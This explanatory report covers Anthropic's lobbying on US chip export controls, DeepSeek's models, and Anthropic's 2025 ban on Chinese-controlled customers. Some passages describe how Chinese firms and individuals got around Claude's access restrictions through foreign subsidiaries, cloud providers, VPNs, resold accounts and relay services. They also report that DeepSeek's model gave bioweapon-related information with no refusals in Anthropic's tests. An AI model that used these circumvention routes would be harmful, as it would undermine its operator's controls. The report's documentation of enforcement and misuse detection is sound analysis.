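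Falling costs also limit how long controls can protect a given capability. At Amodei's rate, something that takes $10 billion worth of chips today would take $2.5 billion worth next year and about $600 million worth the year after. He thought smugglers could hide a trade of $1 billion but would struggle to hide $10 billion. By his numbers, controls delay China by about two years for each level of capability. This matches his comment to ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was unfeasible. He considered a two-year delay very valuable because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 and 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

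Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's success showed export controls had failed. Regulators had never designed them to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Some of DeepSeek's chips had probably shipped before the rules tightened in October 2023. Others, the H20s, were still legal, and he wanted them banned. Any H100s must have reached DeepSeek through smuggling or a shell company abroad.

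Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, drew the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to economise. Amodei rejected this because he thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. DeepSeek's V3 report gives Brookings some support, since it describes at length how the company's engineers overcame the H800's slow connections to other chips. But mixture of experts and a smaller cache would save any developer money, with or without controls.

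Amodei's description of the shortage had changed by January 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said the heads of Chinese AI companies were blaming the chip embargo for holding them back, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the controls had little effect on 2024 models and more on the next generation, as he had predicted in a footnote.

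Other critics doubted that chips would decide the race. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek had taken an expected step, through excellent engineering and no new fundamental idea, but called the belief that export controls could decide the race outdated. Some readers of Amodei's essay objected that a foreign government could steal the first very powerful model. Chips would still matter after a theft, because the thief would need them to run the model for many users or agents at once. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping such models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, and that building a successor from a stolen model was much harder than running it.

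### R1 and the argument over R1-Zero

Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. He thought it essentially replicated o1 and had probably cost very little once V3 existed. Patel and colleagues suspected it had cost a lot. DeepSeek had not said how much computing R1 took, and they believed the figure would show that the company had more chips than it wanted to admit.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, in the version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that appeared in Nature. Training took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, about 5 percent of V3's cost. This supports Amodei's guess, though the figure again leaves out preliminary work, including experiments with a smaller model on A100s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek had received the H800s before they were restricted.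 It also notes that outside estimates of V3's cost ran from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

About two-thirds of the hours went to R1-Zero, a companion model that Amodei's essay did not mention. Readers at the time found the omission strange, and some thought R1-Zero was the more important result. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of showing the model worked examples and rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format.

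For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward counted only correctness and 4 of the 16 answers were correct, each correct answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work.

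R1-Zero showed that a developer with a strong base model could get most of the way to good reasoning without copying anyone else's. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to make R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Amodei was probably comparing R1 with what the leading companies already knew in private, and by that standard it may have been unsurprising, but DeepSeek had published a method that other developers could use.

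Amodei expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly, as spending on the second stage of training rose into the hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. It did not end quickly, since Anthropic still measured the American lead in months in May 2026.

### What he said about DeepSeek itself

Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and that they seemed to him "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He objected to the government they answered to. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on Western models' outputs. Anthropic made its own accusation a year later.

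On ChinaTalk, Amodei was more critical of DeepSeek's attitude to safety. Anthropic tests whether models will supply information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not name the version or give scores, so outsiders could not compare it with other models, though the US government later ran its own safety tests on DeepSeek's models. The result is also mainly about refusals, and a model that answers every question may still know too little to help a competent attacker. Amodei did not consider the models of the time dangerous in this way, but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

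Amodei advised DeepSeek's engineers to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He hoped, above all, that they would come to work in the United States.

At Davos a year later, Amodei was more dismissive of the technology, saying that DeepSeek had heavily optimised R1 for a "finite list of benchmarks". He had made a milder version of this point in his 2025 essay, writing that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. Sun's group, however, tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, and found it among the best models at balancing ability against cost, though not the most accurate.

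## What Anthropic has asked governments to do about chips

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek was his second public appeal for chip controls that month. Three weeks earlier he had made the case to the incoming Trump administration, and Anthropic has since repeated it to the White House, the Commerce Department and Congress. Throughout, the company has asked the government to block sales of advanced chips to China and close the routes by which Chinese companies get them anyway, though its specific requests have changed with the rules.

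### Third countries and the Diffusion Rule

Amodei's co-author on the first appeal was Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Writing in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, warned that Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted the new administration to do three things:

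- Supply data centres in such countries only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts.
- Track exports of AI hardware.
- Keep the largest and most critical data centres in the United States and its closest partners.

Their reason was that gains in AI would compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades. They answered the objection that foreign buyers would switch to Chinese chips by saying that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. They took this as a sign that Huawei could not even meet demand at home.

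The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule later that month, and it did much of what the op-ed proposed. Officials must have been drafting the rule well before the op-ed appeared, so the op-ed at most supported a plan already under way.

On March 6, Anthropic (2025) answered a request for ideas from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing Trump's AI Action Plan. Besides controls on the export of certain model weights, the company made four requests about chips:

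- Restrict the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China.
- Require an agreement between governments before any country with a high risk of smuggling could host a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
- Lower the Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit. Buyers in "Tier 2", the middle group that took in most countries, could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review.
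- Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

On the third item, Anthropic worried that smugglers could place many orders just under the limit. Thirty such orders would total about 50,000 chips, roughly the number Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek and its parent company had in total. Anthropic left the choice of a new limit to the government's End-User Review Committee.

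Amodei defended these requests soon afterwards at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He called export controls the most important national security policy in any field. He put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei and expected Huawei to need ten or twenty years to catch up. He conceded that the controls might be stimulating China's chip industry, but thought that who dominated AI would be decided in the next ten years.

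The administration was by then reviewing the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated April 29, asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule, and not to pause it or move its May 15 deadline while revising it. The company repeated its requests on the licence-free limit and enforcement funding, and suggested letting Tier 2 countries get more chips by signing the agreements it had described in March.

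Anthropic argued against delay because Chinese firms could use the time to stockpile chips. They had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion before the government restricted the chip, on top of about a million delivered in 2024. Anthropic also argued that the rule would become more valuable over time. If China stayed at the current limit while American chips improved, training a model on the older chips could cost ten times as much by 2027. That estimate assumes China neither smuggles nor makes better chips, although much of the same document is about the scale of Chinese smuggling.

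Anthropic also argued on economic grounds that chips and grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build everywhere at once, so limits on foreign data centres would push construction into the United States. It feared that without limits, Chinese firms would come to dominate AI infrastructure as they now dominate solar panels, which American firms developed. Directing scarce chips to the United States would also help American chip buyers, including Anthropic.

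In all of these documents Anthropic credited Trump's first term with starting the controls and presented a Biden rule as their continuation. The Trump administration still abandoned the rule in May. Its likely replacement was extra controls on smuggling hotspots such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, considered this reasonable in the short term but expected smugglers to move to other countries and force further rounds of controls. The November 2026 rule, with its licences for five named countries, looks like one of those rounds.

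### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic's best-known smuggling claims come from the same comment. In a summary published the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, "alongside live lobsters".

Nvidia ridiculed the claims about how chips are smuggled. A spokesperson quoted by The American Bazaar advised American firms to innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. In a statement carried by the Times of Ahmedabad (2025), the company complained more broadly that China had half the world's AI researchers and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

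Anthropic's smuggling stories had sources, but they were poor evidence. The baby bump story came from a 2022 report about a woman who tried to carry more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are used in ordinary PCs, through customs. The lobster story did involve Nvidia GPUs. Another example was an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. At about $230 each, these can't have been top AI chips, since Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at about $23,500.

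The comment also cited a much more serious case, which the jokes left out. Prosecutors in Singapore alleged that local firms had taken part in a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek. Later events have supported Anthropic's main point. By May 2026 it could cite US charges against a co-founder of server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and in December Huang himself accepted before senators that restricted chips were reaching China.

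### The H20 and the argument about dependence

The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic had asked it to, and reversed the decision in July. Anthropic objected in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which it published the day the White House released the plan. The company welcomed much of the plan and agreed with its statement that the United States should deny adversaries advanced computing, but argued that selling the H20 contradicted it.

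Anthropic's technical case rested on the H20's fast memory, which helps most when a model is generating answers. Reasoning models generate a lot of text, and reinforcement learning has them generate many answers to each question, so a chip that is mediocre for the first stage of training can be very useful for this later stage. Anthropic admitted that Huawei's chips had more raw computing power than the H20. But no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, and Trump's Commerce officials had testified that Huawei was struggling to produce in volume.

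Anthropic added that American sales would not divert Beijing from its goal of self-reliance, in reply to the main argument for selling. Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted developers around the world to build on American chips and software. On this view, keeping Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia denies Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to improve.

Chhabra gave a longer answer in his Senate testimony that December. He described China's "dual circulation" strategy as an effort to make China independent of the world while making the world dependent on China. He told senators that the only "addiction" the CCP would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected China to use American chips to fill gaps in its supply until its own firms could do without them, as he thought had happened with 5G telecoms equipment.

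Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the first half of his argument, since a government content to depend on Nvidia would not have delayed H200s that Washington had approved. Because of the delay, permission to sell them also had a smaller effect than Anthropic had feared.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic also backed the GAIN AI Act, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder. The act, an amendment to Congress's annual defence bill, would have made chipmakers fill American orders for advanced processors before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Microsoft supported the measure publicly, and officials in Amazon's cloud unit supported it privately.

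According to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, Sacks and other White House officials told the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that the act would have limited impact because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. Their argument depended on Commerce staying strict, and within weeks Trump had approved the H200. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that the act would restrict older chips that were designed to comply with earlier controls and posed no threat to national security. The H20, the chip at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the administration, was designed to comply with those controls.

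The Senate included the act in its version of the defence bill, but the House version had no equivalent (Nextgov, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025). Negotiators dropped the act after reported resistance from the White House (The Hill, 2025). The January 2026 rule on the H200 contains a weaker form of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not make American customers wait.

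Chhabra testified on December 2, while the defence bill was in its final negotiations. He praised the administration for refusing to sell Blackwell chips and made four recommendations:

1. Refuse to sell chips close to Blackwell in performance, such as the H200, whoever makes them. If AI kept advancing at its current pace, he said, relaxing the controls would look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.
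2. Bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American level, ban more tools for the whole of China, and cut off Chinese factories' access to parts and servicing. He considered equipment the most durable source of leverage, because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but needs a full set of tools to keep producing them.
3. Close the loopholes that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad or use American frontier models remotely.
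4. Work with allies on voluntary standards for trusted AI, modelled on the first Trump administration's Clean Network programme for telecoms.

The first recommendation failed within days, when Trump announced the H200 sales. On January 20, 2026, five days after the Commerce Department published its terms, Amodei said in an interview at Davos, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison only works if one accepts his forecast of what AI will soon be able to do. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous on delivery, an H200 is a general-purpose processor that needs a skilled developer, thousands of other chips and months of work before it contributes to anything like a weapon.

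### The requests of 2026

In the 2028 paper that May, Anthropic grouped its requests under three headings. The first was to raise enforcement budgets and close the loopholes through which China gets chips: smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the equipment controls. Anthropic cited a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It added that fewer chips would also hinder distillation, since a developer still needs some compute to train on a rival model's answers. The second was action against distillation itself, including a law making clear that it is illegal.

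The third request was to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic agreed with Sacks on this, and even with the logic of his argument about dependence. It wrote that locking in American infrastructure abroad now would deny Chinese firms the footholds they need. Anthropic accepts, then, that buyers in the rest of the world will come to depend on American technology, but not that China will, because it thinks Beijing is determined to replace American chips whatever the cost. It cited as evidence an executive at a big Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

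In July the argument shifted from chips to open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the administration was considering measures against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models.

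Amodei denied this in a July 27 statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that the company had never advocated banning the category. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would have better models than America, whether or not those models were open. He argued that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent this, but a shortage of chips might. He therefore again called for a ban on selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on smuggling, along with action on distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

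### Three bills in the defence bill

By then Congress was considering three bills that overlapped with what Anthropic had been asking for since January 2025. A July news report on the website of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes their purposes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip exports to countries such as China. The version in the Senate's defence package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to them for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft.
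- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, as Chhabra had recommended.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, an idea already in the op-ed with Pottinger.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the first bill by 42 votes to 2 in January and the third by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports all three. Beijing protested when the bills entered the defence package, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

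In early September the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, wrote to the armed services committees asking them to remove the bills. It warned that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic supported all three bills and resigned from the council over the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nvidia and AMD also lobbied the administration, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

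The industry's campaign seems to have failed. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package would still allow H200 sales case by case, so it stops short of what Anthropic wants. Congress has yet to pass it.

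### Which requests became policy

| Request | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on chips going to third countries | January 2025 | Partly met by the November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies and on five named countries |
| Tracking of exported chips | January 2025 | Awaiting a vote, in the Chip Security Act |
| Restrictions on the H20 | March 2025 | Met in April 2025, reversed in July |
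| A lower licence-free limit under the Diffusion Rule | March 2025 | Failed when the administration abandoned the rule |
| American buyers first | November 2025 | Bill failed, though the H200 rule has a weaker version |
| No H200-class chips for China | December 2025 | Failed |
| Stronger allied controls on equipment | December 2025 | Awaiting a vote, in the MATCH Act |
| No Blackwell chips for China | December 2025 | Current policy, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would put it into law for 18 months |

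Little in the public record suggests that Anthropic decided any of these outcomes. Only timing links its submission to the H20 restriction, the most suggestive case, which came about five weeks later. Any influence Anthropic had in April was not enough to prevent the reversal in July. Anthropic wrote that many recommendations in the AI Action Plan reflected its submission, but most of its examples concern energy, government use of AI and safety testing, which many others were also asking for.

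The two defence bills offer a better comparison. Anthropic backed chip measures in both years. In 2025 it had the support of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud unit, but the White House reportedly resisted and the GAIN AI Act failed. In 2026 most of the big technology companies opposed the bills, but White House staff gave technical help with the text and the bills survived. Anthropic's position was the same both times, so it can't explain the different outcomes, but the White House's attitude might. Another possible factor is a scandal over alleged spying involving Nvidia, which Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters story from November, named as a likely spur to the legislation.

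Anthropic may have helped in a smaller way by resigning from the trade council. A council spokesperson told Axios that its members agreed the bills would undermine American technology, and the resignation let the bills' supporters cite a large AI company that disagreed. But by the time Anthropic resigned, two of the bills had passed committee almost unanimously and all three were in the Senate package.

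## The 2025 bar on customers controlled from China and other adversary states

Anthropic's terms allow Claude to be used only in supported countries and regions, a list that has never included mainland China. On September 4, 2025, the company began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. It explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from China and other excluded regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries set up elsewhere.

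### How the ownership test works

Anthropic now refuses to serve any organisation whose owners control it from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in such a region. American chip rules had applied to Chinese companies abroad in much the same way since October 2023.

Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 80 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70 percent of a games studio in Dublin. Before September 2025 the studio could buy Claude, because Ireland is a supported country. Under the new rule Anthropic refuses both the holding company and the studio, because the Shanghai company owns 80 percent of the first and, indirectly, 56 percent of the second (80 percent of 70 percent).

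The answer is less clear if both stakes are 60 percent. Multiplying them gives 36 percent, but the Shanghai company still controls the studio through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement did not specify how to calculate indirect ownership, but its broader wording about control suggests that Anthropic would refuse this studio too.

A 49 percent stake passes the numerical test. A Shanghai investor with 49 percent of a Berlin software company would be outvoted by a German founder who held the other 51 percent, but would win most votes if fifty small shareholders held it. Anthropic could still refuse the company in the second case under the wording about control, but the company could not be sure in advance whether it would.

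The rule also bars employees of a company registered in an unsupported region from using Claude, even when they are in a supported one, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). For example, an engineer for a Moscow bank can't use it while working from Lisbon. The ownership test applies only from parent to subsidiary, however, so a German carmaker can use Claude although its Shanghai subsidiary can't.

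### Anthropic's reasons and the cost

Anthropic's first reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It named no statute, but people who make this argument usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that ended up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services, and that they might distill Claude and use it to compete with US and allied companies.

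Majority ownership is an imperfect guide to these dangers. A company with a 49 percent Chinese owner and a large office in Shanghai may be more exposed to Chinese law than a small, wholly Chinese-owned studio in Dublin. But ownership is easier to check than use, because Anthropic can look up a shareholder in a company register but would struggle to find out where a customer's software eventually goes.

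The rule is simple, but it makes Anthropic refuse a games studio on the same terms as an arms maker. Amodei had described a more selective approach in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. According to *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude account bans"), published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost, he said companies could offer China AI services for work such as drug development and energy production while restricting military and other high-risk uses. The September announcement contained no such exception.

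An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, a remark also reported in news agency coverage such as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $5 billion that August, so each $100 million was about 2 percent of that total. The executive's figure was a forecast, and it is evidence about the company's motives only to the extent that the customers left.

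### OpenAI, Google and the Commerce Department

In September 2025, OpenAI's products and Google's Gemini models were also unavailable in China. OpenAI had begun blocking API requests from unsupported countries in July 2024. These limits depended on the user's location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could satisfy them. A commentator quoted by TRT World called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

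On September 29 the Commerce Department adopted a 50 percent rule of its own, known as the Affiliates Rule. It looks similar but has a different target:

| | Anthropic's rule | Commerce's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose subsidiaries | Those of any company headquartered in an unsupported region | Those of companies on certain US government lists, such as the Entity List |
| Size of stake | More than 50 percent | 50 percent or more |
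| Several owners | No stated method | Adds the stakes of all listed owners together |
| What it restricts | Use of Claude | Exports of goods, software and technology under US export law |
| Penalty | Loss of the account | Fines or prosecution |
| What happened next | Anthropic kept it | Washington suspended it for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China |

A foreign subsidiary of Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, would fall under both rules. ByteDance was not on the list, so its foreign subsidiaries fell only under Anthropic's rule. A joint venture split equally between a listed Chinese company and a French one would meet Commerce's threshold but fall just short of Anthropic's. Commerce also follows ownership link by link, so its rule would cover a company held through a chain of 60 percent stakes, a case Anthropic's announcement left unclear.

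For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government went much further than either rule. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer and restored them after the government lifted the order. The order restricted users by citizenship, whereas Anthropic's own rule restricts them by location, employer and ownership.

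### What Chinese customers did

The Decoder reported at the time that, according to the Financial Times, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Anthropic did not name the companies it cut off. The clearest public case came in November 2025, when Trae, ByteDance's coding tool for users outside China, stopped offering Claude.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still reaching Claude through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) named ByteDance and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) attributes the account to people familiar with the matter. If they were right, the rule had failed for ten months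 to keep out some of the companies it most obviously covered.

Cloud services are a particular weakness because Anthropic sells Claude partly through companies such as Microsoft, which have their own contracts with customers. Enforcement then depends on what those companies know about who owns their customers. Anthropic responded to the report by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

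Individuals in China have a separate market for access to Claude. According to TMTPost, a Wired investigation published in June 2026 found people selling Claude accounts and running relay services that pass customers' requests on to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that it was constantly changing its detection methods and pursuing the networks behind these services. Resellers hide their customers from Anthropic, so an ownership test does not help unless Anthropic first detects the reseller.

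Chinese developers also tried to win the customers Anthropic had turned away. Zhipu offered Claude users a migration package within days of the announcement. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had already made their services accept requests in Anthropic's format, so programmers could easily switch to a Chinese model while still using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Chinese models also cost less to use.

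It is hard to tell how many people switched because of the rule, since price and improving quality also drew them to the alternatives. The market in resold accounts suggests that many still preferred Claude a year later. Lo (2026) argued that cutting foreigners off drew attention to China's open models, in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a column in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Lo was writing about the government's June order, which affected customers everywhere and probably drew more attention to the alternatives than a rule aimed at Chinese companies.

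### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and, in some cases, a selfie. It wrote these checks into a privacy policy that took effect on July 8. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), an Anthropic employee said this change concerned a small share of accounts that the company had flagged but not permanently banned, and gave their owners a way to appeal.

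Techzine noted that the privacy policy applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions. The policy is therefore a poor fit for a rule about corporate ownership. A passport shows a person's nationality but not who owns their employer.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported that in late October users began to complain that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, a supported country. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and its published rules do not exclude people by citizenship.

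EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one Chinese passport holder who passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12. Others kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, which a simple ban on Chinese citizens would have prevented. The closures could reflect earlier use from China, a Chinese employer, a resold account or a mistake, and users' reports do not show which.

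The complaints contributed to a rumour that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies. Meduza compared the May and November 2026 versions of the supported-regions page and found them identical. Anthropic had drawn attention to the existing policy while updating its usage rules, and much of the press mistook the reminder for a new policy.

### Reactions in China and at Anthropic

The Chinese users TMTPost quotes treat account bans with weary humour. One, banned after Anthropic's system classified the user as under 18, joked that a ban for being Chinese would have been a natural death, but this was a sudden one. The user had been using Claude for more than a year, at first writing only in English to avoid notice.

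Users also noticed that Claude had gained a Chinese-language interface and accepted UnionPay, China's main card network. Some wondered whether Anthropic had decided to accept Chinese customers or was luring them in to ban them. Chinese speakers in supported countries could use both features, so the additions are weak evidence of a policy change.

Some of the speculation is about Amodei himself, who worked in 2014 at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he helped build a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked in June 2026 whether that job had shaped his view of China, he said he had been there only a year and that his main concerns were mass surveillance and the loss of privacy.

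The announcement contributed to at least one resignation at Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had joined in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned on September 19, 2025 and moved to Google DeepMind. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, attributed about 40 percent of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially the recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Anthropic's exact phrase was "adversarial nations like China".

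Yao attributed the other 60 percent to more complicated reasons, most of which involved confidential information. Yao objected to the company's description of China and did not discuss the ownership test. Yao also believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description. This is one colleague's impression, though Yao had spent a year at the company and was better placed than outsiders to judge. Yao still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI.

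### How far outsiders can judge enforcement

The best figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate includes revenue earned before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts. Anthropic expected the share to fall because it had expanded enforcement in August and September, but said the estimate might change as it found violations it had missed.

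TMTPost puts Anthropic's revenue for those months at about $33 billion, which makes the rule-breakers' share $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. It assumes that a considerable part of this came from Chinese users. The filing does not identify the customers, and the total covers every kind of violation. If even a fifth came from customers excluded by the regional rules, that would be $330 million to $460 million, similar to the revenue the executive had expected to lose. Anthropic may therefore have kept earning much of the revenue it had said it was giving up, from customers its own rules excluded.

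Anthropic also concedes in the filing that offenders can return with new accounts. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), which summarizes the filing's passages on China, Anthropic's compliance measures have not always worked and third parties have got around its controls. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible failing in such filings, so these admissions do not show how common the failures are.

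By mid-November Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or account closures. It had reported closing tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, but people who lie about their identity can evade an ownership rule whatever its threshold. To judge the 2025 rule, outsiders would need to know how many business accounts Anthropic had closed because of who owned them, how long those accounts had been open, and how many it had found through its own checks rather than press reports.

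## Reports of state-linked misuse of Claude

Some people use Claude even though Anthropic's regional rules exclude them, and a few of them work for governments. Since April 2025, Anthropic has published reports on such users and on criminals. The reports draw mostly on Claude's usage logs, and they are the company's most concrete evidence for Amodei's fear that autocracies will use AI against their rivals and their own citizens.

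### How Anthropic makes a report

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team looks for misuse that the company's routine checks have missed. Those checks rely on classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests and answers. For its first report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the team also used software that summarises large numbers of conversations so that investigators can spot patterns. Some leads for the latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came from outside Anthropic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped the company off about propaganda in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake political posts in Kenya.

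Investigators then group linked accounts, such as those that connect through the same server. Each group gets a code starting with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic does not explain the numbers, but most Chinese cases start with 1, Russian ones with 2 and Iranian ones with 3.

The next step is attribution, which may rely on the user's language, targets and working documents, a network address that another company has tied to a known group, or something the user revealed by accident. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly told Claude their cities, employers and jobs.

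Anthropic attaches low, medium or high confidence to many of its judgements. It does not define these levels, but in intelligence work they normally describe the quality of the evidence, and even high confidence falls short of certainty. A level may apply to only part of a judgement. In one 2026 case, Anthropic had low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer, but gave no level for its larger claim that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

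Finally, the team bans the accounts, shares information with governments and other companies, and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic described the cases in its latest report as the most notable and novel it had found, and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse."

### State-linked cases from 2025

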